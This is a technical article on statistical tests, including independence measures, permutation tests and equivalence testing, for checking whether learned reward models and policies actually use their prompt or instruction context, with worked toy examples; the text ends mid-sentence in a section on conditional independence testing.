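# Statistical tests for whether learned reward functions depend on the right context

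## What it means for a reward function to depend on its context

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People cannot judge every output, so developers first fit a reward model, a learned function $r(x, y)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, higher for responses that people would tend to prefer. Developers then use that number in place of human judgement when they train a chatbot or pick among candidate answers. A good answer to one prompt is often a bad answer to another, so a reward model has to use its context, meaning the part of the input that should change how it scores an output. The context is the prompt for a chatbot, but in other systems it may be an image, an instruction or the state of a task. Statistical tests of independence can help check whether a model uses its context,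 but "depends on its context" has several meanings, and a test that suits one of them can mislead about another.

### Scores, gaps and policies

The usual design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, is a language model with a small linear layer on top that turns prompt and response together into one score. The training data are triples: a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general, links scores to choices:

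$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When the two scores are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. When they differ by 2, the higher-scoring option has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

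Only the gap between two responses' scores enters the formula, so adding a quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone to every score changes no preference. Raw scores can therefore vary with the prompt even in a model whose preferences ignore it completely, and tests of preferences should use gaps. The offset still matters for other uses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled responses to many prompts and kept the top-scoring 30%. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of reference responses to the same prompt, which leaves every within-prompt ranking intact. On one dataset of rated responses, the helpfulness of the selected set fell for all six of their main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The offset therefore contained some real information about quality.

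A policy is a learned rule that chooses actions, possibly at random, based on observations and often an instruction. A chatbot is a policy whose actions are words, and a robot controller is one whose actions are movements. The Bradley-Terry formula applies here too. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the standard loop: collect comparisons between fragments of an agent's behaviour, fit a reward model to them, train the policy on that reward, and repeat. A policy can directly learn to ignore its instruction, or it can learn to do so from a reward model that never used the instruction.

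### Why training can leave the prompt unused

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, trace the problem to the training data. The space of possible responses is so much larger than any dataset that each response pair usually appears with only one prompt. If no example shows the same two responses under another prompt with the preference reversed, a model can lower the loss by widening the reward gap between the responses in each pair, based on the responses alone.

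A reward model can more easily ignore the prompt when a simple feature of the responses predicts the labels. Mao and colleagues built a dataset in which the longer response won 80% of the time, so a model could predict most labels from length alone. A one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on it in the ordinary way quickly overfitted to length.

The obvious remedy is to supply the missing examples, and their other constructed dataset does roughly that. For half of the original pairs, they added a copy with the preference reversed and a line in the prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever made the reversal reasonable. A model that ignores the prompt cannot fit both versions. Ordinary training still produced a model whose reward gaps came mostly from the responses, and it now favoured the ones people had originally rejected. It averaged 46.4 on RewardBench,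 a benchmark of preference pairs, against 52.0 for a model trained on the original data alone. This shows that adding contradictory pairs does not guarantee that a model will rely on the prompt, but it is weak evidence about large systems because the model was small and the added lines were formulaic.

*RRM* (2024) states the worry more formally. It splits the causes of a preference into a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and both responses, and an artifact, which depends only on the responses. One of its propositions states that ordinary reward training cannot always determine whether the artifact influences the label. These arguments establish that the loss permits prompt-blindness, but how prompt-blind a given model is has to be measured.

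### Three questions that come apart

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) catalogues the different things people mean when they call an input irrelevant. For reward models, three questions matter most.

- **Functional dependence.** Is there any response whose score changes when only the prompt changes? Formally, is $|r(x,y) - r(x',y)|$ above zero for some $x$, $x'$ and $y$? No data distribution enters.
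- **Statistical dependence.** If prompts and responses come from a particular distribution, does the prompt carry information about the score? A conditional version fixes the response first and looks for further information in the prompt. Either way, the answer belongs to the model and the distribution jointly.
- **Well-directed dependence.** Does the output change with the parts of the context that matter and stay put when the others change? *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) states the second half as a requirement that reward be insensitive to non-causal attributes of the prompt-response pair, such as length or style. Somebody has to decide which attributes those are.

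In a toy example, each prompt requests a short or long response with equal probability, and independently includes or omits the word "please". Three reward functions score each response as 1 or 0. The Length rule gives 1 to long responses. The Request rule gives 1 to responses of the requested length. The Courtesy rule gives 1 to long responses when the prompt includes "please" and to short responses when it doesn't. There are two datasets: the obedient data, in which an assistant always produced the requested length, and the shuffled data, in which a coin flip decided the length.

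| Rule | Score changes if only the prompt changes | Score depends on prompt, obedient data | Score depends on prompt, shuffled data | Score depends on prompt given response, shuffled data | Uses the right part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Request | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Courtesy | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

On the obedient data, a simple independence test wrongly finds that Length depends on the prompt and that Request does not. Length does not use the prompt, but its score tracks the request perfectly because the responses follow the request. Request uses the prompt correctly, but it scores every response 1, so the test has no variation to detect. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate the problem with Length using two bits. If $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and the data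 always have $x_1 = x_2$, the output is statistically dependent on $x_2$ even though the function does not use it. They propose setting the inputs deliberately instead of conditioning on values that happened to occur together.

Shuffling is one way to do that, and it removes the false dependence in Length. Raskutti and colleagues prove the general result that when an experimenter randomises an input, statistical independence and the absence of a causal effect coincide. But that effect is an average over everything else. Under Request, a request for detail raises the score of long responses and lowers the score of short ones, and the two changes cancel. To see the dependence, one has to hold the responses fixed. The gap between a long and a short response is then +1 under a request for detail and −1 under a request for brevity.

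Conditioning on the response does not help with the obedient data, because the response length already reveals the request. Real preference data have a more extreme version of this problem. If every response occurs with only one prompt, the response determines the prompt, so score and prompt are independent given the response for any deterministic reward model, good or bad. Detecting functional dependence therefore requires prompt-response combinations that the dataset lacks. The simplest way to get them is a context swap, which means scoring a response with a prompt from another example.

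### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose an auditor takes 200 response pairs, computes each pair's gap under its own prompt and under a swapped one, and wants to know whether swapping changes the gap on average. The null hypothesis, the claim being tested, is that the average change is zero. A test statistic measures how far the data lie from what the null predicts. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct, not the probability that the null is true.

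The auditor fixes a cut-off in advance, called the level and often set at 0.05, and rejects the null if the p-value is at or below it. Rejecting a true null is a type-I error, or false alarm. When the null is true, a valid test at level 0.05 makes this error at most 5% of the time over many uses. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when dependence of a stated size exists. Effect size is how much the output changes with the context, not how certain we are that it changes.

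People often confuse effect size with certainty. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials that both find a difference of 3. One has a standard error of 2 and yields p = 0.13, while the other has a standard error of 1 and yields p = 0.003. The trials estimate the same effect, even though their p-values make them appear to disagree. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that such misreadings are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

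### One changed score

A reward model is usually deterministic, giving the same prompt and response the same score every time, so a single response that scores differently under two prompts is enough to show that the model doesn't completely ignore context. No p-value is needed. For preferences, the gap between two responses' scores has to change, because an offset that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect which response is preferred. Both scorings have to be run on the same hardware at the same numerical precision. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored three models on another type of processor at higher precision, the new scores correlated with the old at 0.9996 or better, which still allows for small differences. If a policy acts at random, its actions under two instructions can differ even when both come from the same distribution, so the experimenter has to sample repeatedly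 under each instruction and compare the results.

Changing the prompt will almost certainly change the output of any network that processes it, if only by a tiny amount. Exact indifference to the prompt is therefore almost certainly false before the auditor collects any data, and with enough swaps a sufficiently sensitive test will reject it for good and bad models alike. It is more useful to measure how large the dependence is, how often it matters and whether it is in the right direction. *DynaCF* (2026) measures the absolute change in the reward gap between two responses and whether the preference flips. It applies these measures to altered responses, but they can also be used for altered prompts. Testing direction requires swaps with known right answers. Some should reverse the preference, and others, such as a harmless rewording, should leave it unchanged.

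Averages of raw scores can be misleading here. In an example from Mao and colleagues, response A scores 1,000,000 on one prompt in a thousand and 0 on the rest, while response B scores 0 on those rare prompts and 1 on all others. A's average is 1,000 and B's is 0.999, yet B scores higher on 99.9% of prompts. Preference probabilities and flip rates avoid this problem.

### When a test finds nothing

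If the auditor's test gives p = 0.4, the model may still use its prompts, because the study may have been too small to detect the effect. *Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) calculates that detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations between two groups with 90% power, at a level of 0.01, takes 332 people per group. With 50 per group, the same test would detect that difference only about one time in eight. More data does not always help. A test of score against prompt on the shuffled toy data would miss the Request rule at any sample size.

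Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof. The analyst sets a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and the null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least that large. Rejecting this null supports the claim that any effect is negligible. The common procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against effects above the upper margin and one against effects below the lower margin, and both must reject.

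Harms and Lakens illustrate equivalence testing with simulated data from an imaginary trial of meditation for back pain, with 332 patients in each group. Pain on a 100 mm scale changed by −2.30 mm on average with meditation and by −0.39 mm without, a difference of −1.91 mm with a standard error of about 1.16. The ordinary test gives p = 0.101, which by itself doesn't establish whether meditation has an effect. Patients start to report feeling slightly better at a difference of about 9 mm, so the equivalence margin is ±9 mm. The observed difference lies (−1.91 + 9)/1.16 ≈ 6.1 standard errors above the lower margin and 9.4 below the upper one. Both one-sided p-values are under 0.001, so the analyst can treat the difference as too small to matter.

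The Bradley-Terry formula helps the auditor choose a margin for a reward model. The slope of $\sigma$ is at most 1/4, so a change of 0.2 in the gap shifts the predicted preference by no more than five percentage points. Whether five points is negligible depends on what the scores are for, and the auditor has to defend the choice before seeing the data. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out, a result can also be both significant and negligible, because very small effects become detectable in large samples. This should be common with reward models, since auditors can easily query them many times.

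The choice of effect matters as much as the margin. If swapping prompts raises half the gaps by 3 and lowers the other half by 3, the average change is zero. A large enough sample will then pass an equivalence test on that average with a margin of 0.2, even though every gap changed by fifteen times the margin. An auditor who wants to claim that a model barely uses its context should bound the average absolute change or the flip rate instead.

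## Dependence measures and permutation tests

Correlation, the most familiar measure of dependence, relies on averages, so it can miss changes that cancel. Suppose that prompts ask for a shorter answer than usual, leave the length open or ask for a longer one, with equal probability, and code the three types as $X = -1$, $0$ and $1$. Suppose also that the gap $Y$ between a reward model's scores for two fixed responses is 1 when the prompt mentions length and 0 when it doesn't, so $Y = X^2$. The prompt type then determines the gap exactly. Yet the covariance, $E[XY] - E[X]E[Y]$, is zero because the requests for short answers cancel the requests for long ones. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it is also zero.

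In *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues constructed a less tidy case by sampling two independent variables and rotating the resulting cloud of points. The correlation between the coordinates is zero at every angle, but after a 45-degree rotation each coordinate carries a good deal of information about the other. Rank correlations such as Spearman's also miss this dependence.

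Transforming the variables before taking the covariance can reveal dependence that the original covariance misses. In the length example, squaring $X$ gives $\text{Cov}(X^2, Y) = 2/9$, which shows the dependence. An auditor rarely knows in advance which transformation will work, but two variables are independent exactly when $\text{Cov}(F(X), G(Y)) = 0$ for every pair of bounded continuous functions $F$ and $G$. *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures* (Albert, Laurent and colleagues, 2019) uses this general result to motivate its test.

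### HSIC

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) adds up squared covariances over a very large family of transformations. A kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two items are, defines these transformations implicitly, so nobody has to list them. The Gaussian kernel $k(x, x') = \exp(-\|x - x'\|^2/\sigma^2)$ equals 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart, more slowly when the width $\sigma$ is larger. Kernels for text can count the character strings that two passages share.

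With $m$ pairs of a context $x_i$ and an output $y_i$, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the similarity of every context to every other context, which gives an $m \times m$ matrix $K$.
2. Do the same for the outputs with a second kernel, which gives a matrix $L$.
3. Centre both matrices: from each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the mean of the whole matrix. In matrix form this is $HKH$ and $HLH$, where $H = I - \frac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$.
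4. Multiply matching entries of the two centred matrices, add up the products and divide by $m^2$.

Steps 3 and 4 together make up the usual formula:

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{m^2}\,\text{trace}(KHLH).$$

The result is large when pairs of similar contexts tend to come with pairs of similar outputs. Take the length example with one data point per prompt type, and use the simplest possible kernel, which is 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise. The centred matrices are

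$$HKH = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & 2 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad HLH = \frac{2}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 1\\ -2 & 4 & -2\\ 1 & -2 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The products of matching entries sum to 4/3, so HSIC is 4/27, or about 0.15. With ordinary multiplication, $k(x,x') = xx'$, as both kernels, the same formula gives the squared covariance, which is zero here. What HSIC can detect therefore depends on the kernel. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, 2026) states that, for two variables, HSIC is a valid measure of independence if both kernels are characteristic, meaning that each can distinguish any two different probability distributions. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but multiplication is not.

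### Distance covariance, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy

Distance covariance uses the same steps with distances in place of similarities. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, compute all distances between the $x_i$ and all distances between the $y_i$, centre both matrices as above, and average the products of matching entries to get the squared distance covariance. Dividing by the corresponding quantities for $X$ with itself and $Y$ with itself, as in ordinary correlation, gives a distance correlation between 0 and 1. If both variables have finite means, the true value is zero exactly when they are independent. The distance correlation in the length example is 0.56.

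If the analyst squares the distances first, distance correlation reduces to ordinary correlation and can no longer detect the relationship $Y = X^2$. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2013) proves that distance-based statistics and HSIC belong to one family, in which a suitable distance corresponds to a kernel that yields an equivalent statistic.

Mutual information comes from a different tradition. For variables with finitely many values it is

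$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. It is zero exactly under independence, with no kernel to choose. In the length example the prompt settles the gap completely, so the mutual information equals the whole uncertainty in the gap, 0.92 bits. The price is that the formula needs the probabilities themselves, which are hard to estimate when contexts are long texts that each occur once.

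The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, rather than two variables. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the average of a function under $P$ and its average under $Q$, over a family of functions that a kernel defines and whose size it limits. With samples $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the search for the best function reduces to three averages:

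$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i, y_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i, z_j).$$

The estimate of squared MMD adds the average similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. With a characteristic kernel, the true MMD is zero exactly when $P = Q$. HSIC is a special case of MMD. *Differentially Private Permutation Tests* (Kim and Schrab, 2026) defines it as the MMD between the actual distribution of context-output pairs and the distribution they would have if contexts and outputs were independent but each kept its own frequencies. This definition does not square the MMD, so its HSIC is the square root of the one in the trace formula. Published values may follow either convention.

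### What the size of a measure means

All of these measures agree on whether two variables are independent, but they can disagree on how strong a dependence is. The table shows two reward models' gaps between the same two responses under four equally likely prompts. The HSIC column uses the exact-match kernel for prompts and a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$ for gaps.

| Model | Gaps under the four prompts | Mutual information | HSIC | Largest change in predicted preference |
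|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 2 bits | 0.00006 | under 1 percentage point |
| Coarse | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 1 bit | 0.125 | 45 percentage points |

Fine's gaps have twice as much mutual information with the prompt as Coarse's, but Coarse's HSIC is about 2,000 times as large as Fine's. Mutual information depends only on whether the gaps identify the prompt, and differences in the second decimal place are enough to do that. Most deterministic reward models will produce a slightly different gap for every prompt, so their mutual information will be close to its maximum however little they use the prompt.

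A weakness of HSIC is that rescaling a variable can change it. Multiplying Fine's gaps by 100 leaves its mutual information at 2 bits but raises its HSIC to 0.15, above Coarse's. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use this kind of rescaling to prove that with fixed Gaussian kernels no formula can convert HSIC into mutual information. They take two dependent pairs of variables with different mutual information. Shrinking one variable in a pair towards zero doesn't change the pair's mutual information but takes its HSIC continuously to zero, so the two pairs can always be scaled to have the same HSIC while their mutual information still differs.

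Analysts often set the kernel's width to the median distance between data points. HSIC then no longer changes with the units, but it also has the same value for Fine and for a copy of Fine with gaps a hundred times larger. The kernel's scale is also arbitrary. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that doubling a kernel doubles the squared MMD, so a larger value may reflect only a change of units.

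Distance correlation is harder to interpret than its fixed range suggests. For two normally distributed variables, it lies between 89% and 100% of the absolute ordinary correlation. But in a sample it reaches 1 only when one variable is a shifted, rotated and rescaled copy of the other. In the length example, the distance correlation is 0.56 even though the prompt completely determines the gap, so 0.56 does not mean "about half determined".

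The value of the trace formula also depends on the sample size $m$. It is positive for almost any finite sample, even when the variables are independent, and Gretton and colleagues calculate that its average under independence shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. An HSIC of 0.01 could therefore be noise with 50 prompts and strong evidence of dependence with 5,000. This makes HSIC and its relatives more useful as test statistics than as measures of effect size. To use them in a test, an auditor needs to know how large they get by chance when the variables are independent.

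### The permutation test

A permutation test finds out by breaking the pairing. The auditor keeps the contexts in order, shuffles the outputs, and recomputes the statistic. Any remaining association between contexts and outputs is then down to luck. The full procedure is short:

1. Compute the statistic $T_0$ on the real pairing.
2. Draw $B$ random orderings of the outputs, each ordering being equally likely, and compute $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
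3. Let $c$ be the number of shuffled statistics that are at least as large as $T_0$.
4. Compute $p = \dfrac{c+1}{B+1}$ and reject independence if $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the level.

The permutation test relies on exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call a sequence of random variables exchangeable if reordering it in any way leaves its joint distribution unchanged. If the context-output pairs are independent draws from one distribution, and outputs are independent of contexts, then the outputs are exchangeable given the contexts. Given the contexts and the set of output values, the real pairing is therefore as likely as any other.

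$T_0, T_1, \dots, T_B$ are therefore exchangeable too, so when there are no ties $T_0$ is equally likely to have any of the $B+1$ ranks. To get $p \le 0.05$ with $B = 999$, $T_0$ must be among the top 50 of 1,000, which has probability exactly 5%. Ties can only raise $p$. This argument holds for any sample size, so the type-I error stays at or below the level even with ten pairs. It also holds for any statistic, since, as *DOMIC* (2026) notes, the p-value is valid under exchangeability for any function of the sample. A badly chosen kernel therefore reduces power but does not inflate the type-I error.

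Székely and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets of 25 observations, in which two five-dimensional variables were independent and had extremely heavy tails, and tested each dataset at the 10% level. A classical likelihood-ratio test that assumes normal data falsely rejected independence 31% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the permutation test with distance covariance. The permutation test's false-alarm rate stayed close to 10% even though the data lacked finite means, which distance covariance needs in order to characterise independence.

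Leaving out the "+1" in the formula breaks the guarantee. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculate that with 20 shuffles and a level of 5%, $c/B$ would reject a true null with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The problem gets worse with many tests. In their example from genetics, a laboratory tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them. An auditor who tests thousands of prompt features would face the same problem. The correct formula never gives a p-value below $1/(B+1)$, so a test at 5% needs at least 19 shuffles to be able to reject. When random shuffles may repeat, the formula is slightly conservative.

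Auditors have to justify exchangeability from how they collected the data, because *DOMIC* proves that no procedure can certify it from a single dataset. For instance, if a dataset has ten responses to each prompt, the responses to the same prompt form a cluster. Shuffling responses individually would treat related responses as unrelated, so the auditor should shuffle whole clusters.

The choice of what to shuffle also determines which kind of dependence the test detects. Gretton and colleagues took paragraphs from Canadian parliamentary debates and tested whether HSIC could detect the dependence between the English text and its French translation. For their independent data, they matched each English paragraph with a random French one on the same topic, so that a shared topic such as fisheries could not explain a detection. With only ten pairs and a kernel that compares strings of ten characters,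 the permutation test detected the real translations in all 300 repetitions for each of three topics. A cruder kernel that compares word counts missed 9% to 20% of them. When the researchers replaced the shuffles with a formula that approximates the null distribution, the test never detected a translation at that sample size.

The permutation test with the string kernel had false positive rates of 5%, 6% and 9% for the three topics, against an intended 5%. Chance would not easily produce 9% in 300 repetitions, but the repetitions reused a pool of only 289 paragraphs and so were not independent. For auditing a reward model, shuffling within topics is better than shuffling across them, which could give a small p-value even if the model's scores depend only on whether the prompt and response share a topic.

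### Four prompts and four responses

An example small enough to enumerate makes the logic visible. Four responses each answer one of four prompts. Two reward models score all sixteen combinations, with prompts as rows, responses as columns and the real pairs on the diagonal:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3&1&1&1\\ 1&3&1&1\\ 1&1&3&1\\ 1&1&1&3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 3&1&2&0\\ 3&1&2&0\\ 3&1&2&0\\ 3&1&2&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

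Model A scores matched prompt-response pairs 3 and all other pairs 1. Model B scores the four responses 3, 1, 2 and 0, regardless of the prompt. The statistic is the sum of the four scores when each prompt gets a different response. There are $4! = 24$ possible assignments, few enough to check them all.

| Responses that keep their own prompt | Number of assignments | A's sum | Share of assignments where A's sum is at least this high | B's sum |
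|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 1/24 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 7/24 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 15/24 | 6 |
| 0 | 9 | 4 | 24/24 | 6 |

The real pairing gives A a sum of 12, which no other assignment reaches, so $p = 1/24 \approx 0.042$. B's sum is 6 for every assignment, so $p = 24/24 = 1$. The formula $(c+1)/(B+1)$ still applies with full enumeration, using the 23 other assignments as the shuffles.

Every assignment uses each prompt once and each response once, so if a model adds 100 to every score under the first prompt, all 24 sums rise by 100 and the p-value stays the same. The test therefore ignores offsets that depend only on the prompt, which don't affect preferences, and offsets that depend only on the response. The sums can differ only if prompt and response interact, meaning that a particular prompt raises one response's score more than the others'.

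For a deterministic model, two different sums are enough to prove such an interaction. The p-value measures how unusual the real pairing is among all possible pairings. If the real pairing did not affect A's scores, a sum of at least 12 would occur with probability 1/24.

A's small p-value does not measure the size of the effect, since A would get the same 1/24 if it gave matched pairs 1.001 instead of 3. It also does not show which part of the prompt A uses. A model that counts the words shared by prompt and response could produce the same table without checking whether the response answers the question. Finally, the result is weak evidence about other prompts unless the four tested are a random sample from a larger collection.

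B ignores the prompt, as its identical rows show, but its p-value of 1 alone would not establish this. A model that gives 1 to matched pairs and 3 to the rest uses the prompt as strongly as A does, yet it also gets $p = 1$, because the real pairing has the lowest sum and every assignment scores at least as high. A two-sided version of the test would detect such a reversal in a larger sample. With three prompts instead of four, even A could not get a p-value below $1/6$, so the test could not reject at 5%.

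Comparing the real pairing only with assignments in which every response gets a new prompt can make p-values too small. There are nine such complete swaps here, and they do not form a group, even with the original order added. The proof in *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) applies to shuffles drawn from a group, a set of orderings in which undoing one, or applying one after another, always gives a member of the set. Suppose that a model scores one particular combination of prompt and response 100 and all others 0. If the pairing is random, that combination has a 25% chance of being among the observed pairs. When it is, every complete swap breaks it up, so no swap scores as high as the real pairing ($c = 0$) and the test gives $p = 1/10$. A p-value this low should occur at most 10% of the time, but here it occurs 25% of the time. Using all 24 assignments gives the correct value,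 $6/24$.

When each response has one score under its own prompt and another under a swapped prompt, the auditor can instead randomly flip the signs of the differences between the two scores.

### Comparing a policy's actions under two contexts

Testing a stochastic policy requires comparing samples of actions. Suppose a robot arm faces a red block on its left and a blue block on its right. The experimenter tells it several times to pick up the red block, then equally often to pick up the blue block, and records which way it reaches each time. If the policy ignores its instruction, both sets of actions come from one distribution and the labels "red" and "blue" are arbitrary. The experimenter can therefore pool the actions, repeatedly reassign the labels at random, and compute the MMD between the two resulting groups each time. The p-value formula is the same as before.

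Say that the arm reaches left in three of four trials under "red" and in one of four under "blue". With the exact-match kernel, the average similarity is 10/16 within each sample and 6/16 between them. The squared MMD is therefore $10/16 + 10/16 - 12/16 = 0.5$. There are 70 ways to divide eight actions into two groups of four, and 34 of them give a squared MMD of at least 0.5, so $p = 34/70 \approx 0.49$. If the proportions stay the same while the number of trials grows, the p-value falls:

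| Trials per instruction | Left under "red" | Left under "blue" | Squared MMD | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 12 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.012 |

All three rows have the same estimated effect but differ in the strength of the evidence for it. Kim and Schrab prove that, with a characteristic kernel, the power of such a test approaches 1 as both samples grow, for any fixed difference between the two distributions.

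When there are only two possible actions, comparing proportions would work as well as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD is more useful when actions are continuous and have several dimensions. Suppose a robot arm moves 10 cm left or 10 cm right with equal probability under one instruction and stays still under another. Its average movement is zero in both cases, so a test of averages would not detect the difference, but the MMD with a Gaussian kernel is above zero.

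The experimenter still has to choose the kernel's width. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, describe the median distance as a common choice with little theory behind it. In their simulations it gave the highest power for normal distributions with different means, but larger widths did better for distributions with heavier tails. They also found that power falls as the number of dimensions grows. Taking the median over the pooled sample does not raise the type-I error, because relabelling the actions leaves the pool unchanged, but trying several widths and reporting the smallest p-value does. Albert and colleagues developed a procedure for HSIC that combines several widths while controlling the type-I error.

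Exchangeability again depends on the experiment. If all the "red" trials come in the morning and all the "blue" ones in the afternoon, a change in lighting or a loosening joint could produce a small p-value for a policy that ignores instructions. Randomizing the order of the trials prevents this. Each trial should start from the same state, since a policy may act differently just because it sees something different. Successive movements within a trial depend on each other, so the test has to shuffle labels between whole trials. Shuffling them among the 1,600 individual movements in 16 trials of 100 movements each would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

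## Testing conditional independence, and why no test works for every distribution

A simple test of conditional independence shuffles responses only among prompts on the same topic, so that a shared topic cannot explain the result. Two variables $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given $C$ if, once $C$ is known, $A$ gives no further information about $B$. When $C$ has only a few values, such as ten topics, an analyst can test for independence within each value and combine the results. When $C$ is a measurement with many decimal places, or the full text of a response, each value usually occurs only once, which leaves nothing to shuffle. The analyst then has to compare data points with similar values of $C$, and no way of doing that works for every distribution.

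### Dependence that C does not explain

Two variables are independent exactly when no transformation of one has any covariance with a transformation of the other. Daudin published a conditional version of this result in 1980. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, restate it: $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given $C$ exactly when

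$$E[f(A,C)\,g(B,C)] = 0$$

for all functions $f$ and $g$ that have finite variance and average zero at every value of $C$, so that $E[f(A,C)\mid C] = 0$ and $E[g(B,C)\mid C] = 0$.

Any function with finite variance qualifies once the analyst subtracts its average at each value of $C$, leaving a residual, the part of the function that $C$ does not predict. Conditional independence therefore means that no residual of $A$ covaries with any residual of $B$. Pogodin and colleagues use a shorter form of the condition, in which only one of the two functions has to average zero at every value of $C$. This is enough because, if $g$ averages zero at every value of $C$, it has no covariance with the part of $f$ that $C$ predicts.

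He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, prove a version that is easier to work with. It separates out a weight $w$ that depends only on $C$:

$$E\Big[w(C)\,\big(f(A) - E[f(A)\mid C]\big)\big(g(B) - E[g(B)\mid C]\big)\Big] = 0 \quad \text{for all } f, g \text{ and } w.$$

The Request rule from the toy example shows why the weight matters. It gives a score of 1 to responses of the requested length and 0 to others. In the shuffled data, let $A$ be the request, $B$ the score and $C$ the length of the response. At either length, the request averages 0 and the score averages 1/2.

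| Response ($C$) | Request ($A$) | Score ($B$) | Residual of $A$ | Residual of $B$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | detail (+1) | 1 | +1 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| long | brevity (−1) | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| short | detail (+1) | 0 | +1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| short | brevity (−1) | 1 | −1 | +1/2 | −1/2 |

The products average zero, even though the request determines the score at both lengths. Weighting the products by +1 for long responses and −1 for short ones raises their average to 1/2, which reveals the dependence.

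### KCI and GCM

Nobody can check every $f$, $g$ and $w$, so the kernel-based conditional independence statistic (KCI), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2011, covers a large family of them with kernels, much as HSIC does. In He and colleagues' formulation, the calculation for $n$ data points has four steps:

1. Regress $A$ on $C$ and compute a matrix $R^A$ of similarities between the residuals. With multiplication as the kernel, these are ordinary residuals, and each entry is the product of two of them. With a Gaussian kernel, the regression predicts all the transformations of $A$ that the kernel stands for.
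2. Do the same for $B$, which gives a matrix $R^B$.
3. Compute the similarity of every value of $C$ to every other, which gives a matrix $K^C$.
4. Multiply matching entries of the three matrices and average over all pairs of different data points:

$$\text{KCI}_n = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} K^C_{ij}\, R^A_{ij}\, R^B_{ij}.$$

HSIC subtracts one overall mean from each variable, whereas KCI subtracts a mean that depends on $C$. If $C$ is constant, KCI reduces to HSIC. If all the kernels are Gaussian, the true value of KCI is zero exactly when $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given $C$.

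The kernel on $C$ does the work of the weight $w$. When $A$ and $B$ are single numbers with multiplication kernels, the true KCI is

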